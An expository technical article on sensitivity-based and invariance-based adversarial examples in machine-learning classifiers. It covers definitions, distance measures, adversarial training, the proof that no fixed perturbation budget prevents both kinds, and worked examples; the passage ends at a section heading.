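# Sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples

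## The two kinds of adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object in photographs. A sensitivity-based adversarial example makes the classifier change its answer although nothing relevant to the input's class has changed. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the classifier keeps its answer although the input now belongs to a different class. Researchers have studied the sensitivity-based kind since about 2013. Work on the invariance-based kind dates mostly from 2018 onwards, and there is still much less of it.

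In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, faint noise added to an image of a handwritten 3 can change a classifier's output to 5, though people still see a 3. In an invariance-based example, someone redraws about 20 pixels of the clean image so that the strokes form a 5. People now read a 5, but the classifier still outputs 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made this redrawn digit from an image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, they found that classifiers that respond too little to such changes label both versions 3.

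### Labels, distances and budgets

An image $x$ is a list of pixel values, and a classifier $f$ assigns it a class $f(x)$. The true label $O(x)$ is the class the input really has, which for pictures usually means the class people give it. The $O$ stands for "oracle", an imagined judge who is always right. The attacker adds a perturbation $\Delta$ to produce the altered input $x^* = x + \Delta$.

How big is a perturbation? *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three distances in wide use. With pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), they work like this:

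- The $\ell_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ.
- The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's difference, add the squares, take the root.
- The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest difference at any single pixel.

Suppose an image has only four pixels, (0, 1, 0.5, 0), and an attacker turns it into (0.3, 1, 0.1, 0). The pixels change by 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0. Two pixels differ, so the $\ell_0$ distance is 2. The $\ell_2$ distance is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.4.

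The choice of distance matters because the three distances, none of which depends on what the pixels depict, can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders. For example, one alteration to an MNIST 3 might add noise that shifts each of its 784 pixels by 0.1, while another redraws it as a 5 by switching 20 pixels from black to white. The noisy 3 is at a distance of 784 from the original in $\ell_0$, 2.8 in $\ell_2$ and 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$. The redrawn 5 is at a distance of 20 in $\ell_0$, about 4.5 in $\ell_2$ and 1 in $\ell_\infty$. The 5 is therefore much closer to the original than the noisy 3 is by $\ell_0$, but ten times further away by $\ell_\infty$.

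Researchers normally give the attacker a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed under the chosen distance. They then measure a classifier's robust error:

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta) \neq y\}\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the label of the original image, and the bracket equals 1 if at least one change within the budget makes the classifier predict a different label. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no such change exists. The label $y$ stays fixed even if the change makes the image show something else.

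### Training and proving robustness

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method around the same worst case. Their adversarial training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where the loss $L$ measures how badly the model's output fits the label $y$ and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is the defence.

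Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent. The attack begins at a random point within the budget. It works out, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss, and moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction. If a pixel has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the attack pulls it back to the limit. In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back:

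$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

After several rounds, the training procedure updates the model on the attacked image with its original label. Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, compared with 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used $\ell_\infty$ budgets as a stand-in for visual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to later work.

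A classifier that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Certified robustness rules this out for a given input by proving that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues examine an MNIST classifier that is certified on 87% of test digits at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. With that budget, a black background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white stroke pixel can fall from 1 to 0.6, and all pixels can change at once. The proof does not establish that a person would still see the original digit in every such image.

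### The assumption inside the usual definition

In the broadest sense an adversarial example is any deliberately made $x^*$ with $f(x^*) \neq O(x^*)$. As Tramèr and colleagues note, that definition is hard to use because it depends on the oracle. For images the oracle is a group of people, and an automated search through millions of altered pictures cannot stop to ask them about each one. The customary substitute starts from an input the classifier gets right, so that $O(x) = f(x) = y$. An $\varepsilon$-bounded sensitivity-based adversarial example is then an input $x^*$ such that

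1. $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$, and
2. $\lVert x^* - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$.

The definition no longer includes the true label of $x^*$. It assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label, but neither condition checks this assumption.

Their definition of an $\varepsilon$-bounded invariance-based adversarial example does mention it. Again $x$ is an input the classifier gets right, and $x^*$ must satisfy

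1. $f(x^*) = f(x)$,
2. $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$ and $O(x^*) \neq \bot$, and
3. $\lVert x^* - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$.

The oracle returns $\bot$ for inputs that belong to no valid class. The classifier has no equivalent output and must assign a digit even to an illegible blur. Without $\bot$, an attacker could smudge the 3 into a blur and claim success when the classifier still output 3. The definition therefore counts only alterations that produce a recognisable member of another class.

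If every change up to $\varepsilon$ preserves the true label, invariance-based examples exist only at distances greater than $\varepsilon$. If some of these changes alter the true label, both kinds of example can occur within the same budget, and the usual way of scoring classifiers gives wrong results. The table lists the possible outcomes of changing a correctly classified input within the budget.

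| True label | Classifier's answer | What has happened | Error under the usual definition? | Is the answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | correct | no | no |
| same | changed | sensitivity-based example | yes | yes |
| changed to another class | same | invariance-based example | no | yes |
| changed to another class | changed to match | correct | yes | no |

Once the true label has changed, the usual definition wrongly counts a prediction of the new digit as an error and a prediction of the old one as correct.

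Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, had already sorted the literature along these lines. Some definitions compare the new prediction $f(x^*)$ with the old prediction $f(x)$, others with the old true label $O(x)$, and a few with the new true label $O(x^*)$. Only the comparison with $O(x^*)$ guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. The three definitions agree when the classifier was right on the original input and nearby inputs share a true label, a condition Diochnos et al. call "truth proximity". This condition does not hold in general, and for a simple family of learning problems on bit strings, they found that the definitions sometimes gave very different measures of robustness.

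In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) restore the missing condition directly. They use a reference classifier $g$, such as human vision, and call a perturbation adversarial only if it leaves the reference label unchanged, so that $g(x^*) = g(x)$. Under the usual definition, if two inputs of different classes lie closer together than $\varepsilon$, any classifier that gets both right is marked as fragile, because it must change its answer somewhere between them. They argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is partly an artefact of this, and they prove that it disappears under their definition when $g$ is the best possible classifier for the data. Their definition stops penalising classifiers that respond correctly to a real change, but adds no penalty for those that fail to respond.

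Papers still differ on whether to require explicitly that the true label stay the same. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) makes this part of the definition. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) separates "consistent" attacks, which don't change even the score that determines the true label, from all others. Because this condition is stricter than keeping the label, the error rate from consistent attacks is a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the standard robust error is an upper bound. By contrast, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) treats a limit on the size of the perturbation as ensuring that the content of a medical scan stays the same.

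### Changes of any size

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the concept of an invariance-based adversarial example without limiting how far the altered input could be from the original. A neural network computes its answer in layers. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Under the paper's definition, an altered input $x^*$ is invariance-based if its true label differs from that of the original $x$ but some stage of the network's computation gives identical results for both. That stage may be an inner layer, the logits or the final answer.

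These stages differ greatly in how hard they are for an attacker to match. Two images that produce the same values at an inner layer must also produce the same logits, and so the same answer, but many pairs produce the same answer with different logits and different inner-layer values. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, matching the logits means matching 1,000 numbers, so that the network's confidence in every class is the same for two pictures of different things. Researchers study such pairs as metamers, inputs that look different to people but produce the same values in the model.

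Tramèr and colleagues limited the size of the change because, without a limit, the attack is trivial when only the classifier's final answer has to match. An attacker who starts from an 8 could submit any unmodified test digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8, which is just an ordinary test error.

Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out that, without a limit on the size of the change, the same image can be either kind of adversarial example, depending on where the attacker started. Let $x^*$ be an image that people read as a 5 and the classifier labels 3. If the attacker started from a clean 5 that the classifier gets right, the true label has stayed at 5 and the classifier's answer has moved from 5 to 3, so $x^*$ is a sensitivity-based example. If the attacker started from a clean 3 that the classifier gets right, the true label has moved from 3 to 5 and the answer has stayed at 3, so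 $x^*$ is an invariance-based example. The two terms therefore describe the starting point and the altered input together, not the altered input alone. In practice, a limit of $\varepsilon$ often determines which term applies, since $x^*$ may lie within $\varepsilon$ of a clean 3 and far from every clean 5.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, considered the objection that there is really only one kind of failure and rejected it. Their first reply, that an attacker must work from the image given and may not choose a second starting image, is a little weak. Their better argument is that the two failures have different causes. They imagine data with three features, where the true class depends on features 1 and 2, and a classifier that scores 100% on its training data by using features 1 and 3. Because feature 3 is unnecessary, a shift along it changes the classifier's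 answer but not the true class. The classifier ignores feature 2, so a shift along that feature can change the true class without affecting the answer. A defence that stops the classifier from using feature 3 does not make it use feature 2. They admit that real features are harder to separate, but the example shows how one classifier can have two distinct defects.

An invariance-based example cannot always be redescribed as sensitivity-based by changing the starting point. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) uses a constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer. If that answer is 3, a 3 redrawn as a 5 is an invariance-based example. Describing the same image as sensitivity-based would require a clean 5 that the classifier gets right, and there is none. A constant classifier therefore has no sensitivity-based examples for any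 budget, but every alteration that turns a 3 into another digit fools it. Two classifiers can thus score equally against sensitivity-based attacks when only one has learned where the classes divide.

### A history of the names

The terms are older than the definitions, and their meanings have varied. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced the contrast between "oversensitivity" and "overstability". Jia and Liang tested models that answer questions about a paragraph by adding a distracting sentence to the end of it. In one example, the paragraph describes John Elway playing in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the added sentence gives a quarterback named Jeff Dean the jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model answered Elway before the sentence was added and Dean afterward. Across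 sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

Jia and Liang attributed this to overstability, because the models treated a sentence with merely similar words as if it answered the question. But the edits changed the models' answers while leaving the correct answers the same, so these are sensitivity-based examples by the definitions above. The overstability occurs at the level of the single sentence, where the models treat "Super Bowl XXXIII" and "Champ Bowl XXXIV" as the same thing.

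A year later, *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) used the same terms with a different test. Its "Should-Change" edits turn "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee", or "install" into "uninstall", and a model that responds as before is over-stable. The right response does change after these edits, so this use of "over-stable" agrees with "invariance-based".

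Also in 2018, Tang and colleagues borrowed terms from statistics. They treated the original class as the positive one, so a 3 that has been redrawn as another digit but that the model still classifies as a 3 is a false positive, or Type I error. The familiar noise attack produces a false negative, or Type II error. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2018 paper used the terms "perturbation-based" and "invariance-based" instead. Its formal definition of perturbation-based examples did not require the true label to stay the same, though the surrounding explanation did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) added this requirement to the definition. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues replaced "perturbation-based" with "sensitivity-based", which is clearer because both kinds involve a perturbation, but their formal definition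 again left the unchanged label as an assumption.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the existing terms confusing and proposed "fickle" for a model that changes its answer too easily and "obstinate" for one that does not change it when it should. Both definitions state what must happen to the true label. They work with text, where the attacker swaps words from a permitted list, so that list limits the attack rather than a numerical distance.

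Gosch and colleagues' term "over-robustness" comes from the study of graphs, where a model classifies a node, such as a paper in a citation network, partly by its links. People cannot tell by eye whether adding or deleting a few links has changed a node's class, so the definition relies on a reference classifier to decide. In their simulated graphs, this classifier picks the most probable class given how the data were generated. The true label therefore means the most probable class, which may differ from the class the simulation assigned to the node. New terms are still appearing, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026) considers large changes that leave a model's answer the same.

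## The proof that one fixed budget cannot prevent both

The usual robustness objective applies one budget $\varepsilon$ to every input and requires the model to give the input's original label at every point within distance $\varepsilon$. Researchers still use this definition. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) defines a robust network this way, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) scores networks by it, with the same set of attacks as the public leaderboard RobustBench. Tramèr and colleagues proved that if the distance used to measure the budget disagrees with the true labels, no choice of $\varepsilon$ makes this objective sufficient to prevent both kinds of adversarial example.

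### When distance and true label disagree

In Tramèr and colleagues' sense, a distance is aligned with the true labels if, from any starting input, every input of the same class is nearer than every input of another class. If $x$ and $x_{\text{same}}$ share a true label and $x_{\text{other}}$ has a different one, then

$$\text{dist}(x, x_{\text{same}}) < \text{dist}(x, x_{\text{other}})$$

must hold, whichever three inputs one picks. A single exception amounts to distance-label misalignment. This is a very strict condition. Every possible 3, whether thin, thick, slanted or off-centre, would have to be closer to a given 3 than the closest 5 is.

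Pixel distances do not come near it. In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues start from an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball. Noise with an $\ell_2$ size of 24.3 is almost invisible, whereas an edit of size 23.2 removes the ball and leaves a strawberry. The picture that still shows a tennis ball is the more distant of the two. (They admit that the label is a little ambiguous, because there are two objects in the picture.)

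The proof also needs the label-changing distance, the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ another true label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{O(x), \bot\}\}$$

As in the definition of invariance-based examples, an illegible blur does not count. For most tasks nobody can calculate $\varepsilon^*(x)$, but any successful redrawing gives an upper bound. If redrawing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, then $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for that 3 is at most 20 in $\ell_0$.

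### Budgets below and above the label-changing distance

Take an input $x$ with true label $y$ at which the distance is misaligned with the labels. Let $x_{\text{other}}$ be the nearest input of another class, at distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$. Because of the misalignment, some input $x_{\text{same}}$ has the true label $y$ but is at least as far from $x$ as $x_{\text{other}}$ is. Suppose training succeeds at $x$, so the classifier outputs $y$ everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

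If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains no member of another class, so answering $y$ throughout it causes no errors. But $x_{\text{same}}$ lies outside the ball, so answering $y$ throughout the ball does not constrain the classifier's answer at $x_{\text{same}}$. If the classifier gets that point wrong, as it may, the point is a sensitivity-based adversarial example whose perturbation exceeds the budget.

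If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains $x_{\text{other}}$. The classifier still outputs $y$ there, although the true label is no longer $y$, so $x_{\text{other}}$ is an invariance-based adversarial example within the budget. A certificate cannot help, because proving that the output is constant throughout this ball also proves that the classifier gets $x_{\text{other}}$ wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found altered digits of this sort inside the certified budget of an MNIST classifier.

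The proof groups the borderline value $\varepsilon = \varepsilon^*(x)$ with the small budgets. This value fits better with the large ones, because the ball includes its boundary and so already contains $x_{\text{other}}$. The argument is otherwise unaffected.

A small budget allows a mistake on $x_{\text{same}}$, though a good classifier may still avoid it. But a large budget guarantees a mistake on $x_{\text{other}}$ wherever training has succeeded, so more successful training produces more of these mistakes.

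### A worked example in two dimensions

Tramèr and colleagues use a simple task in which the sign of one feature determines the true label. Two features are enough to show the problem, so let each input be a point $(x_1, x_2)$, with true label + if $x_1$ is greater than 0 and − otherwise. From the starting point $(0.5, 0)$, the smallest change that flips the true label is lowering $x_1$ to 0, so $\varepsilon^* = 0.5$ under the $\ell_\infty$ distance. The value of $x_2$ has no effect on the label, so $(0.5, 3)$ is still a +, although it is six times as far from the start as $(0, 0)$, which is a −.

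In two dimensions, an $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the square runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in $x_1$, and every point in it has the true label +. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, it runs from −0.3 to 1.3, and a strip covering 19% of its area has the true label −. The table compares three classifiers on this starting point.

| The classifier answers + when | Usual verdict at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | Usual verdict at $\varepsilon = 0.8$ | Real mistakes within 0.8 |
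|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0$ | robust | broken | none |
| $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 < 0.6$ | robust | broken | sensitivity-based, such as $(0.5, 0.7)$ |
| $x_1 > -0.4$ | robust | robust | invariance-based, such as $(-0.2, 0)$ |

The classifier that uses $x_1 > 0$ is perfect, but it fails the usual test at the larger budget because it correctly switches to − at $(-0.2, 0)$. The classifier with the threshold at −0.4 wrongly still outputs + there and passes the test.

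Training with the larger budget removes the needless dependence on $x_2$ that the smaller one leaves in place. But $(0.5, 0.7)$ and $(-0.2, 0)$ are both 0.7 from the starting point, so any $\ell_\infty$ budget that covers one also covers the other, and training that removes the mistake at $(0.5, 0.7)$ introduces one at $(-0.2, 0)$. Raising the budget past $\varepsilon^*$ therefore replaces a sensitivity-based attack with an invariance-based one.

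The ranking of two classifiers on a whole dataset can also reverse. Suppose half the test inputs are at $(0.5, 0)$ and half at $(-0.5, 0)$. With a budget of 0.4, the perfect classifier has a robust accuracy of 100%, and a classifier that always outputs + has 50%. With a budget of 0.8, the perfect classifier drops to 0% and the constant one stays at 50%. No classifier can exceed 50% at this larger budget, because both squares contain $(0, 0)$ and a classifier assigns only one label to that point.

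A budget of 0.51 would have had the same effect. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) proves that even when classes are cleanly separated, a budget slightly too large can make the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of the data.

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) study the problem for strings of bits, where the distance is the number of bits that differ. They call the usual measure "constant in the ball", and they use "exact in the ball" for the measure that compares the classifier's output with the true label of the changed string. By the usual measure, even the true labelling rule can have a robust error of 100% with a budget of one bit. This happens if the label depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of 1s, because flipping any bit in the set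 changes the true label.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) extends the comparison to rules that require certain bits all to be 1. It proves that with a budget of one bit and all strings equally likely, a constant classifier always has a lower robust error than the true rule. For example, if the rule is "bits 1 and 2 are both 1", a single flip can change the true label unless both bits are 0, so the true rule has a robust error of 75%. A classifier that always answers "no" has a robust error of 25%, because it is wrong only on the quarter of strings that satisfy the rule, and no flip changes its answer.

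The choice of measure is still under discussion in theoretical work. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives a separate definition of robustness for each of the three comparisons that Diochnos and colleagues distinguished.

### Would a better distance help?

One possible remedy is to replace pixel distances with a distance that is aligned with the true labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that is always right, by showing how to turn the distance into the classifier and the classifier into the distance.

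Suppose first that someone has an aligned distance for images of digits. Store one clear example of each digit, ten in all. To classify a new image, measure its distance to each stored example and answer with the label of the nearest. If the new image is a 3, it shares its class with the stored 3 and with none of the other nine. By the definition of alignment, the stored 3 must then be the nearest. The method is right for every image that shows a digit, including images an attacker has altered. (The published proof gets there through limits of sequences, but the definition gives the result in one step.)

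Conversely, a classifier $f$ that always matches the true label would give an aligned distance. The distance between two images would be 0 if $f$ gives them the same label and 1 if it does not, so images of the same class would be at distance 0 and images of different classes at distance 1. This is a distance only in a loose sense, since two different images of a 3 are at distance 0. But any budget of at least 0 and below 1 would allow every change that preserves the true label and no change that alters it.

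"As hard as" means here that a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other with very little extra work. An aligned distance can be used to classify an input with ten distance measurements, and a perfect classifier can be used to compute an aligned distance with two classifications. The lemma rules out the shortcut of first finding an aligned distance, as the easier task, and then using it to train a robust classifier. It does not quantify how hard either problem is or show that a perfect classifier is impossible.

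The lemma also concerns only perfect alignment. A distance that put most same-class images nearer than most images from other classes would still improve on $\ell_\infty$, and the nearest-example method would turn it into a classifier that was usually right.

### Constant, linear and spherical examples

Ever larger budgets lead to the constant classifier, which has no sensitivity-based examples at any budget. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* points out that once the ball covers the whole input space, a constant function scores best under the usual measure. Under the exact-in-the-ball measure, the true labelling rule scores best. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness involves three quantities: accuracy, sensitivity and invariance.

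Linear maps show why sensitivity and invariance need separate measurements. Multiplying an input by a matrix $A$ stretches some directions more than others. The largest singular value of $A$ is the greatest stretch and limits how far a small input change can move the output. The smallest singular value is the least stretch, and a value near 0 means that some large input changes barely move the output. For example, let

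$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step of length 1 moves the output by 1 if taken in the first direction and by 0.01 if taken in the second. A defence that halves the largest singular value makes the map less sensitive in the first direction, but a step in the second still moves the output by only 0.01. If the defence halves the whole matrix, that falls to 0.005.

Some invariance is unavoidable. A linear map from 784 pixels to ten class scores has at least 774 independent directions in which the image can change without changing the scores. This is harmless if moving in those directions never changes the true label, but the map's singular values do not determine whether it does.

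Jacobsen and colleagues used a task from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) to examine both failures in a nearly perfect classifier. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere the point is on. The ideal rule compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15.

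Jacobsen and colleagues' classifier uses only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It compares the length of that part of the point with a threshold midway between the two classes in the training data. For a typical inner point, the used part has length $\sqrt{490/500} \approx 0.990$ and the unused part $\sqrt{10/500} \approx 0.141$. For a typical outer point, the lengths are 1.3 times as large, about 1.287 and 0.184. The threshold is therefore about 1.138, and the classifier gets almost 100% of ordinary test points right.

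The invariance-based attack starts from a point on the inner sphere. It leaves the coordinates the classifier uses unchanged and lengthens the unused part until the point reaches the outer sphere. This changes the true label without changing anything the classifier measures. The sensitivity-based attack starts from a point on the outer sphere. It shortens the used part to just under 1.138, which changes the classifier's answer to "inner", and lengthens the unused part to keep the point on the outer sphere.

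| Attack | Length of used part | Length of unused part | Total move ($\ell_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| invariance-based, from the inner sphere | stays at 0.990 | 0.141 to 0.843 | 0.70 |
| sensitivity-based, from the outer sphere | 1.287 to 1.138 | 0.184 to 0.628 | 0.47 |

A sensitivity-based attack fails on inner points because a point that stays on the inner sphere can never have a used part longer than 1, so the classifier always calls it "inner". An invariance-based attack fails on outer points because any point that moves to the inner sphere is also called "inner", which is its correct new label. This classifier would get a perfect score on a sensitivity-based test that used only inner points.

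Both attacks end at the same kind of point, one on the outer sphere whose used part is short enough for the classifier to label the point "inner". So perhaps the classifier has one defect, which an attacker can exploit starting from either sphere. Jacobsen and colleagues instead describe the attacks as uncovering different failures.

Testing with a fixed budget would hardly reveal this defect. The usual objective covers the whole ball, including the empty space between the spheres. In that space, the ideal rule changes its answer after a move of 0.15 and the defective classifier after about 0.148, so the two look almost equally robust. The attacks distinguish the two because every attack ends on one of the spheres, where the true label is known.

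### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that success on a fixed-budget objective does not guarantee that a classifier avoids both flaws, but some classifiers do avoid both. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier that uses $x_1 > 0$ has neither flaw at any distance, and training with a budget of 0.4 could well find it.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a classifier on the spheres that had neither kind of adversarial example. It was a small network whose units square their inputs, trained on 50 million points without adversarial attacks. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so they could check from the weights that it classifies every point on both spheres correctly. Testing on random points could not have confirmed this, because the same network trained on only one million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, even though they could tell from its weights that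 errors existed.

A second limitation is that the forced mistake arises only if $\varepsilon$ reaches $\varepsilon^*(x)$ and training succeeds at $x$. If the budget is below the label-changing distance of every input, the objective never requires a wrong answer. But the same budget applies to every input, and the label-changing distance varies. Suppose the two-dimensional example also has a starting point at $(3, 0)$, where $\varepsilon^*$ is 3. A budget of 0.4 is safe for both points but leaves most of the + region around $(3, 0)$ unprotected. A budget of 2 suits $(3, 0)$ but is far too large for $(0.5, 0)$. Real data show similar variation. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others.

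A fixed budget does little damage if few inputs lie close to the boundary between the true classes. Chowdhury and Urner measure this by the share of the data within $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier's boundary. If that share is 2%, the most robust classifier's ordinary error is at most two percentage points above the lowest possible.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, instead bound how far the boundary can move. With two classes and no restriction on the classifier's form, the robust boundary stays within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best one, depending on how regular the best boundary is. Both results fit the two-case argument, since they guarantee little damage from small budgets but give no such guarantee for large ones.

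### Counting robustness only up to the true boundary

Suggala and colleagues' definition ignores any change that alters the reference label. If the reference is the best possible classifier for the data, this removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the sense that every classifier minimising ordinary error plus $\lambda$ times robust error is also a best possible classifier, whatever the weight $\lambda$.

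Suggala and colleagues also show that the usual definition leads to a best possible classifier if some best classifier has a margin, meaning that almost no input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point with a different best label. If no best classifier has such a margin, a sufficiently large $\lambda$ always produces a less accurate classifier.

They checked this on simulated points spread evenly over two squares with sides of length 2, centred at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. Points had the label + with probability 0.7 in the right-hand square and 0.3 in the left-hand square. The best classifier splits the squares at $x_1 = 0$, exactly 1 from the inner edge of each, and is wrong 30% of the time. With 100,000 training points and a linear classifier, the error stayed at 30% for $\ell_\infty$ budgets up to 1. Larger budgets raised the error only when the robust term had a large weight in training.

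Because there is no penalty for missing a real change of class, a classifier can pass and still miss one. Suppose the data lie at $(0.5, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, and the classifier again predicts + when $x_1 > -0.4$. With a budget of 0.8, no label-preserving change to either point makes it misclassify, so it passes. But it still predicts + at $(-0.2, 0)$, where the true label is −.

Gosch and colleagues close this gap with a penalty for over-robustness. Their objective for a classifier $f$ and a reference classifier $g$ is

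$$\mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda\big(\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}(f, g) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{\text{over}}(f, g)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary error. $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}$ is the probability that an allowed change produces a sensitivity-based example, and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{over}}$ is the probability that one produces an invariance-based example. In both terms, $g$ gives the true labels. Their Theorem 2 states that if $g$ is a best possible classifier, and the set of classifiers under consideration includes a best possible one, then every minimiser of the whole objective is a best possible classifier.

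A best possible classifier has the lowest ordinary error by definition. It also agrees with $g$, so it changes its answer exactly where $g$ does, and both penalties are 0. Any classifier that disagrees with the best one on a meaningful share of inputs has a higher ordinary error. Neither penalty can be negative, so the penalties cannot offset the difference, and that classifier cannot be a minimiser.

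The ordinary error is essential to this result. Gosch and colleagues consider a two-class classifier that always gives the opposite of the best answer. It has no adversarial examples of either kind, because both definitions start from a correctly classified input. Both of its penalties are therefore 0, even though its ordinary error is as high as possible.

The proof also requires a unique best classifier on the inputs the attacker can produce. Gosch and colleagues work with a newly added node in a simulated graph, where any pattern of links could have arisen by chance, so the data determine the best answer for every altered graph. But redrawn digits may never occur in MNIST, so two classifiers that are both perfect on MNIST can disagree about them.

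Suggala and colleagues give an example in which the data vary in only a few of many dimensions. Training never adjusts the weights on the remaining dimensions, so they keep their random starting values. The resulting classifier is as accurate as possible, but an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of inputs by moving them along the unused dimensions, without changing the true label.

Nearly optimal classifiers can be just as fragile even when the best one is unique. Suppose a classifier gives a typical input a score of 4 and assigns a weight of 0.01 to each of 10,000 irrelevant features. The features' random values mostly cancel out, so accuracy hardly suffers. But an attacker who shifts each feature by 0.08 in the harmful direction changes the score by 8, enough to reverse most answers. For this kind of classifier, Suggala and colleagues prove that ordinary error can be within two percentage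 points of the minimum while attacks succeed on at least 95% of inputs. Ordinary training therefore may not produce a robust classifier, even when the best classifier is also the most robust.

### The cost of knowing the boundary

These positive results all assume that someone knows where the true label changes. The usual objective is still used partly because it avoids this requirement. As Gourdeau and colleagues note, anyone can calculate constant-in-the-ball error at an input from the classifier and that input's label. Exact-in-the-ball error requires true labels for altered inputs that are not in the training set.

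More training data of the same kind may not help. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the true label is either bit 1 or bit 2 of a string, and the two bits are equal in every string in the data, so every training example fits both rules. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. Averaged over the two rules, the exact-in-the-ball error is at least 50%, however many examples the classifier has learned from. If the learner could query the true label of a single string in which the bits differ, that label would identify the correct rule.

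In simulations, researchers can calculate the answer instead of asking people, which is how Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness in graph networks. Chowdhury and Urner propose that a classifier should be constant over the largest ball around each input in which the best classifier is constant. They acknowledge that the size of this ball is hard to estimate from data, because it depends on the unknown best classifier. Their practical substitute sets a separate budget for each example, based on its distance to the nearest training example with a different label.

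## Simulated data in which the true label can be computed

An ordinary test set may contain none of the inputs that an over-robust classifier gets wrong. For example, the MNIST classifier with a certificate at a budget of 0.4 gets most unaltered test digits right, even though the certificate also covers altered images that people read as another digit. Simulated data help researchers study how training produces such a classifier and why its test score does not drop, because they can compute the true label of any altered input.

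### Classes that lie far apart in the dataset

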